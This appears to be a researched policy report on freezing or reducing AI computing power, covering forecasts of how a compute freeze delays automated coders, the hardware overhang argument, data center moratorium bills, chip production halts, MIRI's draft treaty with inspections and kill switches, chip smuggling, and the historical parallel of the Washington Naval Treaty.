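The forecasting group AI Futures Project tried to answer that question with its AI Futures Model. It ran the model with the assumptions of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and simulated a halt in the growth of computing power for experiments and training at two different dates. An automated coder is an AI system that could take over all the programming at an AI company, and superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans.

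| When computing power stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping two years earlier lengthens the delay from about one year to nine. The reasons are clearer in a simplified version of the model that its developers worked through by hand.

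They assume that ten times as much computing for experiments raises research effort 2.5-fold. If computing grows by a factor *k* in a year, research effort therefore grows by

*2.5^(log₁₀ k).*

In the model, computing power for experiments grows about threefold a year now, slowing to twofold by 2030. This raises research effort by 55% a year at first and 32% later. Growth in the number of researchers and programmers adds only about 10–18% a year, because in the model a hundred times as many people raise research effort only about threefold. Computing power therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a freeze in computing power would leave only the other 30%.

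On the first day of a freeze, researchers have the same chips as the day before, and their methods improve just as quickly. As the additional chips they would have received fail to arrive, the pace of improvement gradually falls toward 30% of what it would have been without the freeze. Over the first 12 years, it averages about half of what it would have been.

The freeze also stops developers from using ever more computing for training, which the calculation treats as roughly the other half of progress. Progress therefore runs at about a quarter of its earlier speed (half of a half), and the three years of progress that remained at the start of 2027 take about 12 years. At the start of 2029, an automated coder is only 1.2 years away. Developers already have two more years' worth of chips by then, and the slowdown has too little time to build up before they reach an automated coder.

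These runs freeze computing power but not chip production, since keeping computing power level until 2039 would require factories to replace failed chips. If production stopped, a 9% yearly loss would leave about a third of the stock after 12 years, and if every chip lasted six years, none would be left. Under the model's rule, losing two-thirds of the experiment computing would reduce research effort by about 36%, so a long production halt could delay an automated coder beyond 2039. Wear would matter much less in the 2029 run, which ends after about two years.

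### How the assumptions compare with 2026

The assumption that computing power for experiments is growing threefold a year looks low for the leading developers. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Capacity may grow faster or slower than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar but rents rose in 2026.

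With fourfold growth, more computing would account for about 80% of the growth in research effort instead of 70%, and a freeze would slow progress more. That pace probably can't last, because the two companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers that start with a 20% share and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, so the model's slowdown to twofold growth is plausible.

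The assumptions about labor may be further out of date. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. A year at that pace would multiply it about 4,000 times. The model assumes that a hundred times as much coding labor only doubles research effort, so this increase would raise research effort about 3.5-fold in a year. That would still be far more than the 10–18% that the simplified calculation allows for people. In the model, more coding labor alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold, because researchers still need computing to test their ideas.

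A freeze would limit this source of growth too. Coding agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so developers with a fixed stock would have to run fewer experiments to run more agents, unless they could make the agents use much less compute.

The date when an automated coder would arrive without a freeze matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. The rapid adoption of coding agents suggests that one could arrive before 2030. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A research group's work differs from programming at an AI company, so this result doesn't rule out an early arrival. If an automated coder would otherwise arrive in 2028, a freeze at the start of 2027 would probably delay it by closer to the one year in the 2029 run than to nine years.

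### The hardware overhang argument

A common objection to pausing AI is that chips would pile up in the meantime, creating unused potential known as a hardware overhang. Suppose governments ban the training of more capable models for three years but let factories keep making chips, and the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ends, the stock is almost 16 times as large, and a developer with the same share of it as before could immediately train a model with almost 16 times as much computing. Improvements that would have come over three years might then arrive within months, leaving little time to test each new model or adapt to it.

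However, the extra chips would only give developers the computing power they would have had without the ban. If they had also stopped looking for better methods, their methods would still be three years behind. If methods and computing power contribute equally to progress, as in the simplified calculation, developers would make up about half of the three years and remain about a year and a half behind. The ban would still have delayed AI, but AI would advance more abruptly when it ended. Whether that is better than steady progress depends on how well governments and safety researchers used the delay and how dangerous sudden jumps are. If research on methods continued during the ban, openly or in secret, the jump would be larger and the remaining delay shorter.

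A ban on training better models would probably lead companies to buy fewer chips, as supporters of a pause also argue, but it wouldn't stop the buildup. OpenAI already used about half its computing for inference in 2025, and customers would still want to use existing models more. Companies might also buy chips to be ready for the end of the ban.

Stopping chip production avoids most of the problem. If factories later restarted at their old rate, the first year would add about 60% of the stock that existed before the halt, instead of multiplying it by 16. Even 60% might be too high, since factories idle for years would need time to recover their skilled staff and suppliers. Developers could still accumulate better methods during the halt and apply them to the new chips as they arrived.

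A production halt would not remove the existing overhang. The five largest developers use less than half of the world's AI computing, and only part of that goes to research. Assuming a six-year hardware life, over 90% of the original capacity could still be working in the third year of a halt. If one of these developers found a much better training method then, it could try to rent far more of that capacity than it had used before.

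## Proposals to stop adding chips or to remove them

Governments that wanted less AI computing could act before chips wear out. Proposals range from blocking new data centers, which would leave every existing chip running, to destroying chips that still work. Stopping only the supply of new chips would often help companies that already own some, while restricting existing chips would cost those companies money almost immediately.

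### Blocking new data centers

Voters have already begun with the mildest approach, which is to restrict data centers. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to do so in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A local limit may send a project somewhere else, so these measures probably won't reduce total computing power much unless a great many places adopt them.

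A national ban would be harder to avoid. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, even at half-built sites. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack (an NVL72 rack needs more than 70) or cool its hardware with liquid. The ban would last until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and several other matters, and expressly ended it.

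The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it's unclear whether owners could still replace old racks with new ones. If they could, computing power would keep growing inside existing buildings, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. If the bill banned such replacements, US capacity would stop growing almost immediately. Chipmakers would then want to sell abroad, but the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

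Companies with unfinished buildings and tenants who had signed long leases on them would bear most of the cost. Owners of working data centers would face less new competition, so they would probably charge higher rents.

The bill has made little progress. In March, the Associated Press's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

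### Stopping chip production

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare a worldwide halt in AI chip production with other plans in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. They see no technical obstacle to shutting down fabs and confirming the shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, but they report that built-in hardware for tracking chips does not yet have working prototypes.

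Knaan Harpaz (2026), a technology executive, makes a similar proposal in *We need a hardware moratorium now*. He would ban new accelerators for data center training clusters and enforce the ban through export controls on the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the same accelerators can do both training and inference, so the ban would probably have to cover nearly all of them.

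A production halt would take effect slowly, because owners would first install the chips already made, and capacity would then fall only as chips wore out. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades without controls on existing chips, but that this depends on how soon it starts. By the end of 2026, the stock of chips may be four times as large as when they wrote in July 2025. In the AI Futures Model, too, a freeze delays AI much less if it starts later.

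Chipmakers and their suppliers would lose most from a production halt, while chip owners and their lenders would probably gain from higher rents. AI developers that rent computing would pay more, and so would their customers. Knaan Harpaz expects a severe market correction and probably a recession, at a total cost in the trillions of dollars.

### Restricting what existing chips may do

Governments could also leave chips where they are and limit their use. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions.

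The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total arithmetic involved, and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the higher limit in less than three hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as that limit allows, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal.

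People could keep using existing models, and developers could still retrain them using up to 10²³ FLOP. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft also bans research into more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips.

Unlike a production halt, a training ban would hurt chip owners by freeing chips already in use. If the five largest developers used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, a ban could have freed up to 19% of the chips then running. Developers would have to find other uses for those chips or give up their leases, and rental prices would probably fall.

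Several US bills would restrict AI models without limiting the number of chips:

- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a court could dissolve a company that broke the law.
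- **The AI Kill Switch Act** has sponsors from both parties. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a model that threatened catastrophic harm, according to Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world on board*.
- **The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts** would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. SAFE AI was still a discussion draft on December 4, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

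None of these is law. The first could affect chips already in use, although its sponsors emphasize future systems. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If a regulator decided that some current models qualified, the chips running them would also need other uses.

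Restrictions on models can take effect within days, and they are the easiest measures to reverse because the chips and usually the models remain available. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone.

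### Gathering chips at monitored sites

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner running them continuously could reach the approval threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the outright ban.

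The treaty proposal predicts that its limit will affect few hobbyists, but the limit also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The *DumpsterCluster*, whose 128 old V100s have 2,048 gigabytes in total, would therefore fall under the treaty. Its parts would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. As old chips get cheaper, more small owners could exceed the limit.

Large data centers could stay in private hands and keep operating where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to larger sites and use them remotely. The draft's main text allows 120 days for all of this, but an appendix gives a slower schedule for registering clusters:

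| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time an owner could complete a banned training run. Owners of the largest clusters could break the limit within hours, but those clusters are the easiest to find. The slower schedule seems more realistic than 120 days, since governments would have to trace thousands of small buyers.

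A large owner would pay modest direct costs for cameras, inspectors and better security. The rules on resale and repair could cost more over time. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. They could sell to buyers in other member countries fairly freely, but hardly ever to anyone else. They would also need permission to salvage parts from broken AI hardware, although using salvaged parts is one of the cheapest ways to keep old servers running.

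Production could continue under the draft if inspectors tracked every chip from the factory to a declared site. The US and China could cap yearly output at a level that would replace aging chips and allow "modest expansion". If the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents and 0.5% to 9% of it fails each year, replacing the failed chips would take 250,000 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year. About 30 million would be added in 2026 if growth continues at its recent pace. Even at a 9% failure rate, a cap that allowed only replacements would cut production by 85% from that level.

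### Do AI chips last only a few years?

The draft usually lets members sell each other chips, but it requires both the US and China to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that a country could use such equipment to make chips for many years after leaving the agreement, whereas the life cycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the remark.

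It describes current practice fairly well, but owners usually replace chips because better ones have come out. The draft agreement would ban research into better chips, so owners would have much less reason to retire chips that still work.

Physical wear would then matter most, and the records from Delta, Amazon and Google suggest that many chips would last longer than "a few years". Even at Titan, the least favorable case, most GPUs in the hottest positions survived for six years.

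Factories pose the longer-lasting problem, as Scher and colleagues argue, because they can keep making chips. But a country that imported chips under the agreement and then withdrew could still train large models for years, so the agreement's effectiveness would depend heavily on its withdrawal rules.

### Switching chips off or destroying them

A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, it would have to send all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the US and China approved, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this would be difficult. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and kept working on weapons despite sanctions. Members could use cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort if a country seemed to be developing superintelligence.

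Scher and colleagues also mention steps that could be taken in advance to make withdrawal harder. The US and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running. Both would require trustworthy hardware. They think retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years once governments had located them, but designing a system that could resist a capable state could take two to five years.

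The draft would also require owners to power down chips whenever inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing. This would reduce computing power immediately, but owners could switch the chips back on later. While the chips were off, owners would earn nothing from them but still owe money on their loans. Destroying the chips would make the loss permanent for both the owners and society.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and closing the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to respond. They decided to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they expect inspections to work. The case for destruction would be stronger if inspections failed.

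Buying all the chips would be expensive but perhaps not impossible for large governments. Fifty million H100-equivalents would cost between $400 billion and $1.05 trillion at $8,000 to $21,000 each, the range implied by the price of an NVL72 rack. The upper total is close to Epoch AI's estimate of one year's AI capital spending. Both totals exclude buildings, lost profits and canceled contracts.

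The cost of buying chips from their owners could depend greatly on what governments did first. Stopping production would make existing chips scarcer and more expensive, while banning most uses would cause their market price to collapse. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but courts don't treat every restriction on its use as a taking. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could pay owners to hand over chips early, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved them to monitored sites, but don't estimate the total cost.

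### A limit that adjusts to breakout time

Fixed limits weaken if researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing. A proposal from September 2026 would instead set limits by breakout time, the time a capable group would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

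The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years for AI because estimates could easily be wrong. If the estimate were three years and the truth were one, there would still be time to respond, but an estimate of one year could turn out to be four months. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. For example, a pause that allowed stronger models might be as safe as one that allowed weaker models and twice as many chips.

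The limits would change with the technology. If a better training method leaked, the authority could delete the most capable permitted model or let each company hold fewer chips. The author already favors deleting some of the leading models of September 2026 because they could speed up research on their successors.

Such adjustments could require governments to remove chips much faster than they wear out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, and governments relied only on chip limits to keep breakout time constant, they would have to cut each company's allowance by two-thirds a year. After three years, one chip in 27 would remain, compared with about three in four if wear removed 9% a year. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would have to be very effective.

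Owners would also find their chips harder to finance. Lenders already struggle to predict how fast rents will fall. An adjustable limit would require them to predict scientific leaks and political decisions as well.

### Could inspectors find the chips?

The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that a pause would fail because rivals couldn't check that others were complying. Inspectors can examine a nuclear plant, but AI depends on data, methods, chips and skilled people spread across many places. The United States and China would each suspect the other of continuing in secret.

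Supporters reply that inspectors can check chips and factories more easily than AI models. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that large data centers need conspicuous power lines. A hidden site could use diesel generators instead, but with 200,000 chips it would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day, according to the article's rough calculation.

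This argument is strong for the biggest sites and much weaker for small ones. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and think fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. A reader of Knaan Harpaz's proposal asked how hard it would be to hide training spread across many small sites. Harpaz answered that this is why he would control factories, since he doesn't think anyone can verify limits on computing or software. Controlling factories would restrict future chips but not the millions already in use.

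Many chips have already escaped official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's later estimate. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, so even a small share of the total could matter. If inspectors missed 1% of the stock, they would have missed about 120,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and could miss 500,000 at the end of 2026.

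Finding a chip also doesn't reveal what it is doing. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needed much faster links than inference did. They warn that better training methods could make this less reliable, and that dangerous uses of an existing model would be harder to detect than training a new one. Until better technology exists, they propose stationing inspectors at data centers or switching the chips off.

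### Would China keep making chips?

Export controls alone haven't stopped China from making advanced chips. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter US controls. A halt that covered only US allies could therefore give China time to catch up.

But a phone processor is weak evidence that China could supply its own data centers. The jump in Chinese prices for old A100 servers after the 2026 smuggling crackdown suggests that domestic accelerators were too few or not good enough. Knaan Harpaz puts China two or three generations behind in AI chips and thinks it might welcome a freeze that kept the gap from widening. He admits that China might refuse, and that this could lead to confrontation, even military confrontation.

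To avoid this problem, MIRI's draft would make China a joint leader with its own inspectors. That answers an objection to a one-sided halt, but it requires cooperation that critics consider unlikely. Scher and colleagues agree that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

### Who would oppose a halt?

Halting AI becomes more expensive as companies invest more in it. Knaan Harpaz argues that a halt in 2023 would have cost investors tens of billions of dollars, whereas by early 2026 seven large technology companies made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Loans spread the risk further, especially if insurers and pension funds finance chips on the scale Nvidia hopes. One reader doubted that the cost of a halt was rising as clearly as Harpaz argues.

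These investors wouldn't all have the same interests. Nvidia would oppose a production ban, but chip owners and their lenders would have much more reason to resist a training ban or compulsory removal. A government might therefore find it easier to ban production of new chips first.

Customers would lose least under plans that let existing models keep running. Even then, they would miss out on better models, and a production halt could make current services more expensive as demand grew. Supporters consider these losses acceptable because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, but people who think the danger is much smaller have little reason to accept them.

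The US midterm elections improved the prospects for some limits. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But President Trump sees AI as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a limit and every member voted on the override, united Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

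Tighter export controls could pass sooner, since both parties have pushed for them in the year-end defense bill. They would affect which countries get new chips but wouldn't necessarily reduce the total.

### Scrapping battleships

Governments have agreed to destroy expensive working equipment before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty named the ships to be scrapped and that the navies gave up dozens. The countries also agreed to stop building new battleships for about ten years, with a few exceptions, so the treaty reduced both existing fleets and new construction.

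The Washington Naval Treaty required its signatories to make condemned ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect and to finish scrapping them within 18. Breaking up a battleship left steel to sell but destroyed almost all of the ship's military value. The treaty also allowed some conversions. The US turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, five years after the treaty expired. Moving chips from training to permitted inference would be far easier to reverse, because owners could switch them back without rebuilding anything.

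Paying for the ships was simpler than paying for chips would be. Governments already owned the finished ships, so scrapping them required no compensation and saved the cost of crews and fuel. They had to consider what to pay private shipyards only for the unfinished ships. Most AI chips belong to companies, many of which have borrowed against them or promised their use to customers. Battleships were also much easier to count than chips, which can be hidden in an ordinary office building.
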